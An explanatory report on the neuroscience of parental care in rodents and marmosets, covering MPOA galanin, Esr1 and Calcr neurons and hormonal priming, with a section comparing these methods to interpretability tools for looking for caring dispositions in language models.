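# Is caring behavior a dedicated circuit, and could interpretability find one in AI models?

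## What would it mean for care to have its own circuit?

Parental care is the behavior by which adult animals keep alive young that could not survive alone. Mammals depend on it heavily because most of their offspring are born helpless. In rodents, where neuroscientists have studied it most closely, the adult carries stray pups back to the nest, licks and grooms them, crouches over them to nurse, and builds up the nest. Mothers usually provide the care. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that fathers take part in only 3–5% of mammalian species, though animals other than the parents help in 30–50%. The same adult may tend an infant at one time and neglect or attack one at another.

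Researchers can now increase or decrease caring behavior in mice by manipulating small groups of neurons. Many of these neurons are in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a small region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Researchers have not settled whether the mouse brain contains a circuit dedicated to care. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, left open whether parenting has its own circuits or uses general social ones, and he and Jamieson still considered this a central question in August 2026.

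### Three things called care

A mouse that carries a pup to the nest performs an act of care. An observer can count such acts, and any one of them might come from something close to a reflex. Crayfish and squid have escape behaviors of that kind, in which a few "command neurons", or even a single one, set off a movement that happens fully or not at all.

Care can also mean a motivational state, an internal condition like hunger that makes a whole family of actions more likely. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, lists features that distinguish such states from reflexes. Many different stimuli can cause the state, and it can lead to many different actions, which he calls "fan-in/fan-out". The state also varies in intensity and lasts for a while. Adolphs writes mainly about fear and aggression, but these features apply well enough to care. A parent in a caring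 state would respond to a cry, a smell or a touch, and would fetch, groom or nurse as needed.

The third meaning is a lasting concern for another's good, which this report calls an other-regarding disposition. It is a stable tendency to act for the other's good that outlasts any mood, as distinct from a single helpful act or from knowing what help is. A parent who has it will keep food from a hungry child on the morning of an operation, although feeding is usually the caring act. The disposition and the motivational state ordinarily produce the same behavior, so they can be told apart only in unusual cases, when the habitual act would do harm or when helping brings the helper nothing. Mouse experiments bear mostly on actions and motivational states, whereas people who ask whether an AI model cares about them usually have the disposition in mind.

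### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Experimenters judge a candidate structure by three properties. It is sufficient for a behavior if activating it produces the behavior, necessary if removing it abolishes the behavior, and selective if the intervention leaves other behaviors unchanged. Selectivity gets the least attention but often matters most, because removing anything a mouse needs to live, such as its lungs, would also end its parenting.

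A dedicated circuit for care would be a set of connected units that controls caring behavior and does little else. Activating it should make an indifferent adult care for a pup in a wide range of circumstances, but should not make it fight or mate with another adult nearby. Removing the circuit should end care without affecting feeding, mating, movement or the sense of smell.

Care may instead come from a distributed network with a hub, a node that gathers many inputs and coordinates many outputs without doing the whole job itself. Scientific American's *A Command Center in the Mammalian Brain Orchestrates Parenting Behaviors* compares this layout to an airline's hub-and-spoke routes, with signals arriving from all over the brain and leaving for separate destinations. The predicted effects depend on where the experimenter intervenes. Activating the hub should bring on several parts of parenting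 together, while activating one outgoing route might make the animal groom pups but not carry them. Disabling the hub should disrupt most parenting behaviors, though some might survive through connections that bypass it. Disabling an input region might remove only the animal's response to one cue, such as pups' cries.

It is also possible that no part of the brain is dedicated to care. Care would instead come from general social circuitry that also produces mating, aggression and companionship, depending on the context and the animal's internal state. The effects of activating this circuitry should then vary with that state and with which other animal is present. The animal might groom a pup, but court or attack an adult. Removing the circuitry should impair several social behaviors at once.

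These hypotheses overlap. The hub hypothesis concerns layout, and a hub could consist of cells that serve parenting alone or cells that also serve mating. The dedicated-circuit and general-machinery hypotheses differ on selectivity, which researchers can easily misjudge from a region-wide experiment. Kohl points out that most brain areas take part in many behaviors, so activating a large share of an area's neurons should produce effects that vary with context. Those effects would suggest general machinery even if the area contained several small, intermingled groups of specialized neurons that the experiment had activated together.

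*Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* warns against affirming the consequent. If a circuit controls aggression, manipulating it will alter aggressive behavior, but seeing that change does not prove that the circuit controls aggression. Adolphs notes that stimulating a circuit is sufficient only if the other components are intact. Necessity is complicated by backup routes, which may let an animal manage without an important group of cells. Kohl goes further and holds that no single population of neurons can be strictly necessary or sufficient for a behavior, since behaviors arise from activity across the whole brain. On that view, "sufficient" is shorthand for "activating it was enough in this setting" and "necessary" for "the animal failed without it in this setting", and this report uses the words that way.

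Jamieson and Kohl ask whether a region belongs to the parental circuit only if it is selectively active during parenting and necessary or sufficient for it, or whether influencing care is enough. If influence is enough, the circuit would include much of the cortex and most of the brain's chemical signaling systems, and the term "the circuit for care" would mean little.

### How neuroscientists test a circuit

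The oldest method is the lesion. An experimenter destroys a small patch of brain with electric current or a chemical and observes what the animal can no longer do. Everything in the patch dies, so lesions don't show which types of cell mattered or how they were connected.

Newer methods use genetics to get around this. Different types of neurons use different genes, and a gene that only some neurons use can serve as a marker. Galanin neurons, for instance, are MPOA cells that make the signaling molecule galanin. Researchers breed mice in which the marked cells also produce an enzyme, Cre, and then inject a modified virus carrying a new gene that works only where Cre is present. Depending on the gene, the marked cells will glow, become vulnerable to a poison or respond to light. The marker never matches a behavior perfectly, because some cells that take part in the behavior lack the marker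 and some that have it do something else.

To find out which cells are active during a behavior, researchers often look for c-Fos, a gene that neurons switch on after they have been active. They let a mouse tend pups and later examine its brain tissue for cells in which c-Fos is on. The method covers the whole brain but is slow and indirect. The signal takes minutes to hours to appear, and biologists do not fully understand which patterns of firing trigger it. Some variants permanently label the active cells so that experimenters can find and manipulate them later. Swanson, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, caution that one of the most common variants may label cells over a period as long as 24 hours, which can include cells that were active during behaviors other than parenting.

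Electrodes record neurons' individual electrical pulses as they happen and time them very precisely, but cannot show on their own what type of cell fired. Another way to record activity is with calcium indicators, proteins that brighten when calcium flows into a firing neuron. An optical fiber measures the combined glow of a marked population, and a tiny implanted lens can resolve single cells.

None of this shows that the cells cause caring behavior. To test whether they are necessary for it, researchers can kill the marked cells and spare their neighbors. Mouse cells lack the receptor for diphtheria toxin, so researchers can give that receptor to the chosen neurons, wait until the animal is grown, and inject the toxin, which permanently removes those neurons.

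Optogenetics uses light to switch genetically chosen neurons on or off. It is reversible and can test both sufficiency and necessity. The neurons receive a gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein that moves charged particles across the cell's membrane. One opsin, from a green alga, makes neurons fire within milliseconds of a flash of blue light, and others silence them. An implanted optical fiber delivers the light. Lighting the cell bodies affects every region the cells reach, but lighting the far ends of their axons affects mainly one projection, the connection from one group of neurons to a particular target. Experimenters can therefore test the connections of a supposed hub one at a time.

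### What there is to look at inside a language model

Companies train language models to be helpful, but they cannot tell from helpful answers alone whether a model has a stable tendency to act for people's good or has only learned what its trainers reward. If such a tendency had an identifiable structure inside the network, developers could check for it, notice when further training weakened it, and perhaps strengthen it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI systems.

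A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a further step transforms the result. The vector for "bat" may at first represent both the animal and the sport, then stop representing the animal if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

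The network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every input, much as the firing of neurons does. Training fixes the network's weights, which are more like the brain's wiring.

An activation vector with thousands of entries marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. To find one for generosity, a researcher could collect stories in which a character acts generously, collect comparison stories, average the activations for each set at some layer, and subtract:

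v = (average for generous stories) − (average for comparison stories)

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built directions for 171 emotion words in much this way, using stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written itself. Once a researcher has v, she can measure how far the activation a for any new text lies along it. She can also steer the model by replacing a with a + s·v, for a chosen strength s, and observe how the output changes.

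Researchers find a direction of this sort by starting from a concept they already have, but they can find features without one. A feature is an internal pattern that responds to a recognizable concept or situation, and it seldom matches a single artificial neuron. Many researchers think networks hold more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations of neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has said that neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and that features combine into the model's internal state as words combine into sentences.

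A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to find features in a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and too many nonzero entries. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers then gather the texts that most strongly activate a given entry, or feature, and commonly ask another language model what those texts have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label, so a label such as "concern for others" is a guess based on examples.

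The other two interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes neurons, features or a direction, usually by setting their values to zero or to an average. In activation patching, researchers take an activation from a run on one input, insert it at the same place in a run on another, and measure how the output changes.

| In an animal | Nearest equivalent in a model | Where the pairing is loose |
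|---|---|---|
| c-Fos, electrodes, calcium indicators | Reading activations | Brain methods sample some cells, or report late. A researcher can read every activation in a model exactly, as often as she likes. |
| Choosing cells by a genetic marker | Choosing a direction or an SAE feature | A marker picks out physical cells. A different SAE may divide the same activations into different features. |
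| Destroying cells | Ablation | An animal may recover over days or weeks. In a model, later layers can compensate within the same run. |
| Driving cells with light | Steering | Light acts on chosen cells. Steering usually shifts many artificial neurons at once. |
| Nothing close | Activation patching | No one can copy a brain's activity from one moment and insert it into another. |

Even comparing ablation with destroying cells requires caution. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that suddenly silencing a brain region can disrupt the regions downstream of it, so a behavior may disappear during silencing yet return after a permanent lesion. Ablating part of a model for a single run is more like silencing a region than permanently damaging it.

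A caring state may also persist differently in a mouse and a language model. In a mouse, it would presumably consist of activity that continues from one minute to the next. A language model can use attention to look back at activations from earlier tokens, so it can keep track of a character's emotional state, Sofroniew and colleagues observe, without any activation that stays on throughout. A search for a constant "caring" signal could therefore find nothing in a model that tracks care well.

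The least settled question is what a positive finding would mean. Adolphs distinguishes being in an emotional state from having the concept of it. His example is S.M., a patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She could describe fear and its usual causes, yet she handled snakes and spiders without showing any. He remarks that a language model, like S.M., would have the concept. Mice probably lack such concepts, so neurons that are active while a mouse tends pups are unlikely to be neurons for thinking about parenthood. A model trained on novels, letters and advice columns, however, needs some representation of care just to predict what a devoted mother will say next, whether or not it has any disposition to care itself.

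## Where in the brain is parental care located?

In 1974 Michael Numan reported that damage to the medial preoptic area (MPOA) disrupted female rats' care of their pups. Miyamichi (2024), in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, credits that work with establishing the region's importance. Jamieson and Kohl write that rats with such lesions stopped retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, but had no gross problems with movement or perception. The effect was therefore at least partly selective.

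Some lesions had less clear effects. Noonan and Kristal (1979), in *Effects of Medial Preoptic Lesions*, used implanted electrodes to damage the MPOA of pregnant rats a day before they gave birth. Some of the rats were slow to begin retrieving pups and building nests. Others had trouble only with the nests. All the rats licked their pups normally. Electrodes do not destroy the same tissue in every animal, which may account for some of the variation. Even so, licking seems to have depended less on the MPOA than nest building did.

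Researchers have since repeated the lesion experiment in mice, sheep and marmosets. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area* (Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues, 2022) also lists hamsters, rabbits and California mice. The paper's own experiment used marmosets, which are the closest of these species to humans. These small monkeys usually bear twins, and the parents and older siblings take turns carrying them. By the fourth week the twins together weigh about 30% as much as a parent, and a marmoset carrying an infant eats, plays and moves around less.

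To measure care, Shinozuka and colleagues put an infant in a basket in one cage, opened a tunnel from the next cage, and timed how long a family member took to come and let the infant climb on. They then recorded how often the carrier bit the infant or rubbed it off. Chemical lesions in the central MPOA made helpers much less tolerant of being climbed on, and the helpers carried infants less overall. Their general health and the other behaviors tested did not change.

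These experiments show that the region matters, but not which of its cells do. Miyamichi notes that the MPOA also takes part in sexual behavior, temperature control, thirst and sleep. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) report in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* that the wider preoptic area has more than 70 molecularly distinct types of neuron. Miceli explains, in a thesis that reviews this early work, that lesions farther to the side, in the lateral hypothalamus, had also disrupted maternal behavior. Numan therefore proposed that the MPOA acted through the nerve fibers on its lateral side.

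### The galanin neurons

Wu, Autry and colleagues, working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, looked for the cells responsible for parental care in mice (*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, 2014). They made use of the fact that virgin females usually tend unfamiliar pups, whereas virgin males usually attack them. The same males become paternal about three weeks after mating, when their own pups would be born.

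Researchers put pups in with mice and later examined the mice's brains for c-Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells. Many cells in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) had been active in fathers and virgin females that cared for the pups, but not in virgin males. Mating also activated MPOA cells, though mostly different ones. About 70% of the active cells were the same when a mouse repeated a behavior half an hour later, compared with only 20–30% when it parented once and mated once.

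Wu and colleagues then checked which of some two dozen genes the active cells were using. Galanin stood out, but most of the cells that were active during parenting did not make it, and most galanin neurons showed no sign of having been active. Galanin neurons made up 44% of the active MPOA cells in mothers, 38% in virgin females and 33% in fathers. Of all the galanin neurons in the MPOA, only 27% were active in mothers, 25% in virgin females and 17% in fathers.

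To test whether mice need these neurons to care for pups, the team injected a virus that killed the neurons by making them produce part of diphtheria toxin. The virus destroyed about 60% of the MPOA's galanin neurons on average and left those in neighboring regions unharmed. Virgin females that lost more than half stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Most mothers with losses that large failed to retrieve their pups, whereas control mothers retrieved all four. Among males tested three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 with large losses were paternal, compared with 9 of 12 controls. None of the mothers or fathers attacked pups.

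Across 23 virgin females, the number of surviving galanin neurons correlated fairly loosely with time spent on maternal behavior (R = 0.46), accounting for about a fifth of the variation. There was stronger evidence that the neurons' role is selective. Males that had lost most of their galanin neurons moved normally and fought other males as usual, and killing a similar share of a different group of MPOA cells, which make the enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase, had no effect on parenting. But the males that had lost galanin neurons were also slower to mount females and spent less time mounting them, which would not be expected if the neurons served only care.

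In the opposite experiment, Wu and colleagues chose virgin males that attacked pups and made their galanin neurons sensitive to light. They switched on a laser for one to four seconds whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. Six males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but refrained in 16 of 18 trials with it and groomed the pups often and at length. The light also made fathers groom their pups more but crouch over them less. A separate study, *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (2020), confirmed that activating these neurons can drive parental behavior in male mice. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Parental controls*, Dulac concluded that male mice have the neurons for fatherhood but that something normally represses them.

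Killing the neurons made mice retrieve less, crouch less and build fewer nests, but the only parental behavior that activating them produced was grooming. Wu and colleagues suggest that the laser may not have reproduced the neurons' natural firing pattern, or that the other behaviors require other cells to be active at the same time. The timing may also have mattered, since the laser never came on before the male had reached a pup. The same stimulation also made males less aggressive toward other males and more active in general.

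### Separate outputs for separate parts of care

Four years later, Dulac's laboratory traced the galanin neurons' connections in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018). The team first used a modified rabies virus that travels backward from a neuron to the cells sending it signals, and then stops. The galanin neurons received direct input from more than 20 brain areas in both sexes. The MPOA itself was the largest source, with about 20% of the input cells. Other inputs came from areas that handle reward, pheromones and emotional states. The inputs active during parenting differed depending on the animal's sex and whether it had young.

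The team next filled the galanin neurons with a fluorescent label and followed their axons to about 20 target areas. Most of these areas also send input to the galanin neurons.

A single neuron could in principle send branches to many of those targets. To check, Kohl and colleagues injected tracers of two colors into two target areas at a time. The tracers travel back along the axons to the cell bodies, so a neuron that reached both areas would contain both colors, but few did. The cells projecting to a given target also tended to occupy their own zone within the MPOA. The galanin neurons therefore form largely separate pools, sorted by where they send their signals. Kohl notes in his review that some other populations in the hypothalamus mostly send out branched projections, so this sorting is not a general feature of the region. The inputs are less sorted, with each pool receiving signals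 from a broad mix of areas in somewhat different proportions.

The researchers recorded from the galanin neurons as a whole before turning to single pools. Activity rose when a mouse sniffed, groomed or retrieved a pup, and it barely changed when the mouse met another adult. Carrying a pup-sized cracker had no effect, which rules out jaw movements as the cause. Activity also did not rise during crouching and nest building, although Wu and colleagues had found that mice crouched less and built fewer nests after losing these cells. The neurons may trigger a state that outlasts their activity. Alternatively, crouching and nest building may depend on the earlier steps, since a mouse must gather its pups before it can crouch over them.

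Kohl and colleagues then studied three pools in detail. One projects to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a midbrain region that helps carry out instinctive actions. Another projects to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), which contains dopamine neurons important for motivation and reward. The third projects to the medial amygdala, which processes social odors. The team recorded from each pool, then shone light on the ends of its axons to activate or silence only that projection. To measure motivation, they counted how often a mouse climbed over a barrier to reach pups.

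| Target of the pool | Activity during natural parenting | Activating the projection | Silencing it in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray | Rose during grooming | More grooming in both sexes, fewer attacks on pups by virgin males, no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area | No significant change | More barrier crossing in both sexes, no change in how mice treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
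| Medial amygdala | Rose during most pup-directed care | Less fighting between males, less sniffing of male intruders by females, no change in how mice treated pups | No effect on behavior toward pups or intruders |

Grooming and barrier crossing thus changed independently, and silencing had the opposite effect to activation on both. The neurons hardly branch, so light on the axons in one target is unlikely to have activated the other pools much. The groups were small, mostly 9 to 13 animals, and the grooming effects were statistically significant by modest margins, with P values of about 0.03 to 0.04. The barrier results were stronger.

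The evidence for the medial amygdala pool is weaker because silencing it had no effect. Kohl and colleagues suggest that this pathway may be so inactive in virgin females that there was little to suppress. If the activation result holds, these neurons help a parent indirectly by reducing its interest in other adults while it cares for pups.

### Males that crossed the barrier and attacked

A transparent barrier divided the cage, with the nest on one side and four or five pups on the other. For six minutes, a laser activated the axons in the VTA for four seconds out of every ten. Both females and males climbed over the barrier more often, and the virgin males then attacked the pups.

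The light made the mice work harder to reach a pup. This was not just restlessness, because they moved no faster or farther in an open arena and treated adult intruders as before. An observer who counted only barrier crossings would have scored the males as more parental, even though they went on to bite the pups they reached. In virgin males, therefore, activating this projection was enough to increase approach but not to produce care.

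Activating the projection to the PAG had nearly the reverse effect. Males attacked pups less and groomed them more, but did not climb the barrier more often to reach them. Ordinary parents both treat pups well and work to reach them, so the two are hard to tell apart without an experiment of this kind. The distinction matters for any claim to have found a mechanism for care, because an animal's effort to reach a pup does not by itself show why it is making that effort.

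Kohl and colleagues still conclude that the VTA projection specifically mediates parental drive, reasoning that in natural conditions it is active only during parental interactions. Their recordings give this limited support. Activity in the pool did not change significantly during parenting, and it rose weakly in only 4 of 12 mice as they entered the nest. Silencing the projection in virgin females is better evidence, because these females had already shown parental care and crossed the barrier less when it was silenced. In males, the light may have strengthened whatever they were already inclined to do with a pup.

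Mice can also retrieve objects that need no care. Kohl reports in his review that stimulating MPOA cells that have a certain estrogen receptor makes mice retrieve both real pups and rubber ones.

### Which cells count as parental?

Those cells belong to a second population that researchers have linked to parenting, the MPOA neurons that use *Esr1*, the gene for estrogen receptor alpha. A third population uses *Calcr*, the gene for the calcitonin receptor. The three groups overlap because one neuron can use several of these genes. According to Jamieson and Kohl, about 80% of galanin neurons also use *Esr1*. In mothers, 70–85% of *Calcr* neurons use *Esr1*, but only about 20% make galanin.

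The *Esr1* neurons seem to be most important for approaching and retrieving pups. Their activity rises before the mouse acts, and activating them triggers retrieval, whereas activating galanin neurons triggers grooming. The two groups' projections to the VTA also appear to work differently. Stimulating the *Esr1* neurons that project there makes mice carry pups to the nest, while stimulating the galanin projection only makes them cross the barrier more. Kohl thinks greater motivation could explain the retrieval, but considers the question open.

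*Esr1* neurons are a poor candidate for a dedicated circuit. They make up more than half of MPOA neurons, compared with about 20% for galanin neurons. They also affect mating and torpor, a state in which an animal saves energy by letting its body cool. *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons* (2026) found that activating *Esr1* neurons made virgin male mice less likely to attack pups and also lowered their body temperature. Kohl doubts that researchers learn much more from manipulating such a large share of a region's cells than from older methods that didn't distinguish between cell types.

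The *Calcr* neurons are a narrower group. In mice, silencing them disrupts maternal care, and activating them reduces attacks on pups by virgin males. Miyamichi called them the most clearly defined parental population as of early 2024. Shinozuka and colleagues found that *Calcr* neurons in the marmoset MPOA were also active during infant care, and they aimed their lesions at the part of the MPOA that contains those cells.

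Logeman and colleagues, also in Dulac's laboratory, narrowed the search to neurons that use both the galanin gene and *Calcr*, which form one molecular type in single-cell surveys. These neurons were active when mothers, fathers and virgin females handled pups, but not in virgin males that did not care for pups. As with galanin neurons in general, their activity did not rise during crouching or nest building. When the researchers silenced them in seven virgin females, using a drug that acts only on engineered receptors, the females retrieved pups less well and most attacked them. Wu and colleagues saw very similar effects after killing galanin neurons of every type.

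Activating the narrower group in five mice increased grooming and delayed attacks, but had no effect on retrieval, nest building or crouching. Because this more precise target gave the same limited result, it is less likely that Wu and colleagues saw only grooming because their laser also activated galanin neurons with unrelated functions. This makes it relatively more likely that other cells must also be active.

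Miyamichi raises the open question of how neuron types defined by the genes they express relate to the pools that Kohl and colleagues defined by their targets. The neurons with both galanin and *Calcr* might supply all the pools, or mainly one of them. Until someone finds out, "the parenting neurons" could refer to several different sets of cells, depending on how the experimenter chose them.

### A hub in a distributed network

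Some of the other cells that help produce parental behavior may lie in the neighboring anteroventral periventricular nucleus. Logeman and colleagues studied a group of excitatory neurons there that respond to pups only in mothers. When they activated these neurons in virgin females, the females retrieved pups and began building nests sooner and crouched over the pups for longer, but did not groom them more. The share of active cells among those with both galanin and *Calcr* also rose in these females, from 13% to 46%. Activating the galanin cells directly had not produced the changes in retrieval, nest building and crouching, so the neighboring group presumably also signals to other parts of the network. Silencing this group in mothers had no notable effect, so other routes can evidently serve the same function.

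Further along the circuit, care depends on systems that also have other functions. The VTA sends dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and damage to the outer part of that region impairs retrieval and grooming in mother rats. Pups are strong rewards for rats. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which female rats pressed a lever to gain access to pups, in one comparison more often than for cocaine. In virgin female mice, dopamine neurons in the VTA are most active when the mouse touches a pup, and this response shrinks as she gets better at retrieving. Silencing these neurons during contact makes her later retrieval worse. The dopamine signal therefore seems to help the mouse learn to retrieve, as it does with other rewarded actions.

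The PAG is closer to the muscles, and lesions in rats show that its parts contribute to different actions. Damage toward the back and side reduces the arched posture mothers use for nursing, whereas damage toward the front disrupts retrieval of pups. Kohl and colleagues also worked out how galanin neurons probably promote grooming through the PAG. About 90% of galanin neurons inhibit the cells they contact, and in the PAG those cells are also inhibitory, so active galanin neurons should release other PAG neurons from inhibition. Consistent with this, a drug that blocks inhibition in the PAG makes rats lick and groom their pups more. Retrieval uses a related route to the PAG, from a broader set of inhibitory MPOA neurons.

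Damage to other brain regions also interferes with care. Jamieson and Kohl report that rats retrieve pups less after lesions of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which helps turn signals from pups into motivation. Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex makes it harder for rats to carry out maternal actions in the right order. Female mice need the left auditory cortex, but not the right, to recognize pups' calls. A mother can usually still care for her pups after losing one sense, but losing two or more causes severe problems.

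On this evidence, Jamieson and Kohl reject the idea of a single parenting center and describe a "distributed architecture" instead. They still place the MPOA in the middle of this network and call it a hub. Lesions there remove several parts of parenting at once, as one would expect of a hub, and activating single outputs produces parts of the behavior separately. They suggest that the galanin neurons may mainly represent an instinctive emotional state that makes caring actions more likely, rather than specify particular actions. That would fit the finding that a mouse needs these neurons to crouch even though their activity does not rise while it crouches.

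Jamieson and Kohl leave open whether this network is dedicated to parenting, although they also write that a large body of work has established "dedicated neural circuits" for parental behavior. They think settling the question will require recording the same identified neurons during parenting, mating and aggression.

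## How do hormones and experience turn parental care on?

Virgin male mice have galanin neurons, yet they usually attack pups. A virgin female rat tends to ignore or avoid pups, but a few weeks later, after a pregnancy, she would retrieve and nurse her own. The change takes days or weeks, and substances in the blood cause some of it. Logeman and colleagues cite early experiments in which virgin females began carrying pups to the nest after receiving blood plasma from nursing mothers.

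Plasma contains hormones, signaling molecules that reach the whole body but act only on cells with a matching receptor. Four of them matter most for maternal care. The ovaries make progesterone and estradiol, a form of estrogen. Levels of both rise during pregnancy and fall sharply at birth. The pituitary gland releases prolactin, which supports milk production. Neurons in the hypothalamus make oxytocin, which strengthens contractions during birth and later triggers the release of milk.

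The order in which these hormones rise and fall matters, as do their amounts. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments on rats without ovaries. Estradiol shortened the wait before the rats began caring for pups, and progesterone alone did not. But rats that had first received progesterone for 4 to 10 days responded to lower doses of estradiol. In mice, estradiol brings on maternal behavior within hours of progesterone withdrawal, but prolonged exposure to estradiol makes mice worse at retrieving pups and building nests.

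Well-timed hormone treatment speeds up the start of mothering, but mothering can also start without it. According to *Distinct Effects of Estrogen on Mouse Maternal Behavior* (2016), untreated virgin female rats start mothering after about a week, while rats given hormones that mimic those around birth start after a few days.

### What pregnancy does to galanin neurons

*Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this change to the galanin neurons of the MPOA. The researchers first had to separate the effects of pregnancy from those of practice, since mice that meet pups repeatedly may get better at caring for them. Ten females met pups at regular intervals before, during and after pregnancy. Another nine met them only twice, as virgins and on day 18, late in pregnancy. Ten females without ovaries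 also met pups repeatedly.

By day 18, all the pregnant females retrieved pups, in about 40 seconds on average, compared with about 480 for virgins. They also crouched over the pups more and spent more time in the nest. Females that had met pups only once before showed the same changes, but females without ovaries did not. Most of the changes remained a month after birth, when hormone levels had returned to baseline.

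The team then used a virus to delete the gene for either an estrogen receptor or the progesterone receptor in the MPOA. Losing either receptor completely blocked the rise in pup retrieval, crouching and time in the nest during pregnancy. Deleting the gene only in galanin neurons had the same effect. These females made contact with pups as quickly as other mice did. They still cared for pups poorly after giving birth, so the hormonal events of birth evidently could not make up for the preparation they had missed during pregnancy.

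These deletion experiments used small groups of 5 to 13 mice, but the result was the same for both receptors. It shows that the receptors are necessary for the increase in care but not for care itself. Virgin laboratory mice often spontaneously show some care, and deleting either receptor throughout the MPOA did not change how they treated pups.

Recordings from brain slices showed how the hormones had changed galanin neurons. Late in pregnancy, these neurons fired less at rest, and more of them were silent. They were also more excitable when the experimenters injected current, and less likely to enter depolarization block, in which a strongly driven neuron stops firing. They received more excitatory input and had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive signals. MPOA neurons that did not make galanin showed no equivalent changes.

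Estrogen made the galanin neurons quieter at rest and more excitable, while progesterone gave them the extra inputs. Neurons without the receptor for one hormone still showed the other hormone's effect. Excitability returned to its earlier level right after birth, and resting activity within about a month. The added inputs lasted, so they are more likely to explain why mothers keep caring after their hormone levels fall.

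Ammari and colleagues also watched galanin neurons in five living mice through implanted lenses. They detected 162 active neurons when the mice were virgins but only 77 late in pregnancy. A smaller share responded while a mouse retrieved a pup. However, the neurons' responses to pups were stronger and differed more from their responses to other animals and objects, and this selectivity lasted at least a month after birth. The researchers propose that reducing background activity makes the signal for parental actions clearer, which is plausible but rests mainly on correlations.

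The finding may also help explain why activating galanin neurons with light makes mice groom pups but not retrieve them. The light activates many of the neurons at once, whereas a pregnant mouse seems to use a sparse, selective group of them to retrieve pups.

### Prolactin in mothers and fathers

Prolactin stays high after birth. Jamieson and Kohl report that mice without prolactin receptors in the MPOA do not care for their pups, although they still produce milk. *A reduction in voluntary physical activity in early pregnancy in mice* (2021) reports a repeat of this experiment in which the mothers again abandoned their litters. Prolactin in the MPOA also affects behavior unrelated to pups. Mice normally run much less on a wheel as soon as they become pregnant, but mice without the receptor did not slow down in the first three days.

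Mothers may not need full prolactin signaling. *Prolactin-mediates a lactation-induced suppression of arcuate kisspeptin neuronal activity* mentions unpublished observations that most mice still mother normally after losing about half of this signaling in the MPOA.

Prolactin acts partly through the brain's reward system. In *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, Clarkson, Perkinson and colleagues (2026) studied MPOA neurons that respond to prolactin and project to the ventral tegmental area. This projection was active during contact with pups. Stimulating it released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females interact with pups more. Removing prolactin's action on it prevented the usual increase in contact after birth. The researchers interpret this as greater motivation. But animals can be motivated to reach pups without being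 motivated to care for them. When a laser activates the galanin projection to the ventral tegmental area, virgin males also work harder to reach pups, and then attack them.

Logeman and colleagues found that prolactin also acts on the excitatory neurons next to the MPOA that respond to pups only in mothers. It appears to make these cells sensitive to oxytocin by activating STAT5b, a protein that switches on genes, including the one for the oxytocin receptor. The same cells in virgins had almost no oxytocin receptors. A drug that mimics oxytocin made the cells much more active in brain slices from mothers but had no effect on them in slices from virgins.

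To see whether this affects behavior, the team gave ten virgin females a prolactin receptor that was always active in these neurons. These females retrieved pups and began building nests sooner than ten controls, and they crouched over the pups for longer. In mothers, deleting either the prolactin or the oxytocin receptor from excitatory cells in the area slowed retrieval but did not affect nest building, grooming or crouching.

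Oddly, deleting a receptor slowed retrieval, but silencing the neurons themselves had no notable effect. Logeman and colleagues suggest that losing the receptor may have changed the circuit over time, which brief silencing would not do. The deletion also affected three other types of excitatory cell in the area, although the researchers think these are less likely to be responsible. The neurons seem to boost maternal care but not to be necessary for it.

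Findings also differ on whether galanin neurons stay more excitable after mice give birth. Logeman and colleagues studied the galanin neurons that also use the *Calcr* gene. In mothers, these cells could take nearly twice as much current before they stopped firing as they could in other mice. Ammari and colleagues recorded from galanin neurons in general and found that the gain in excitability had disappeared by then. The gain may last only in the neurons that use *Calcr*.

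Fathers become parental without pregnancy. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* compares male mice, which can become caring fathers, with male rats, which normally do not. Certain dopamine neurons in the hypothalamus suppress the release of prolactin. In male rats, these neurons fire together in slow waves, about one every six seconds, while in male mice the waves come about every two seconds and are not synchronized across neurons.

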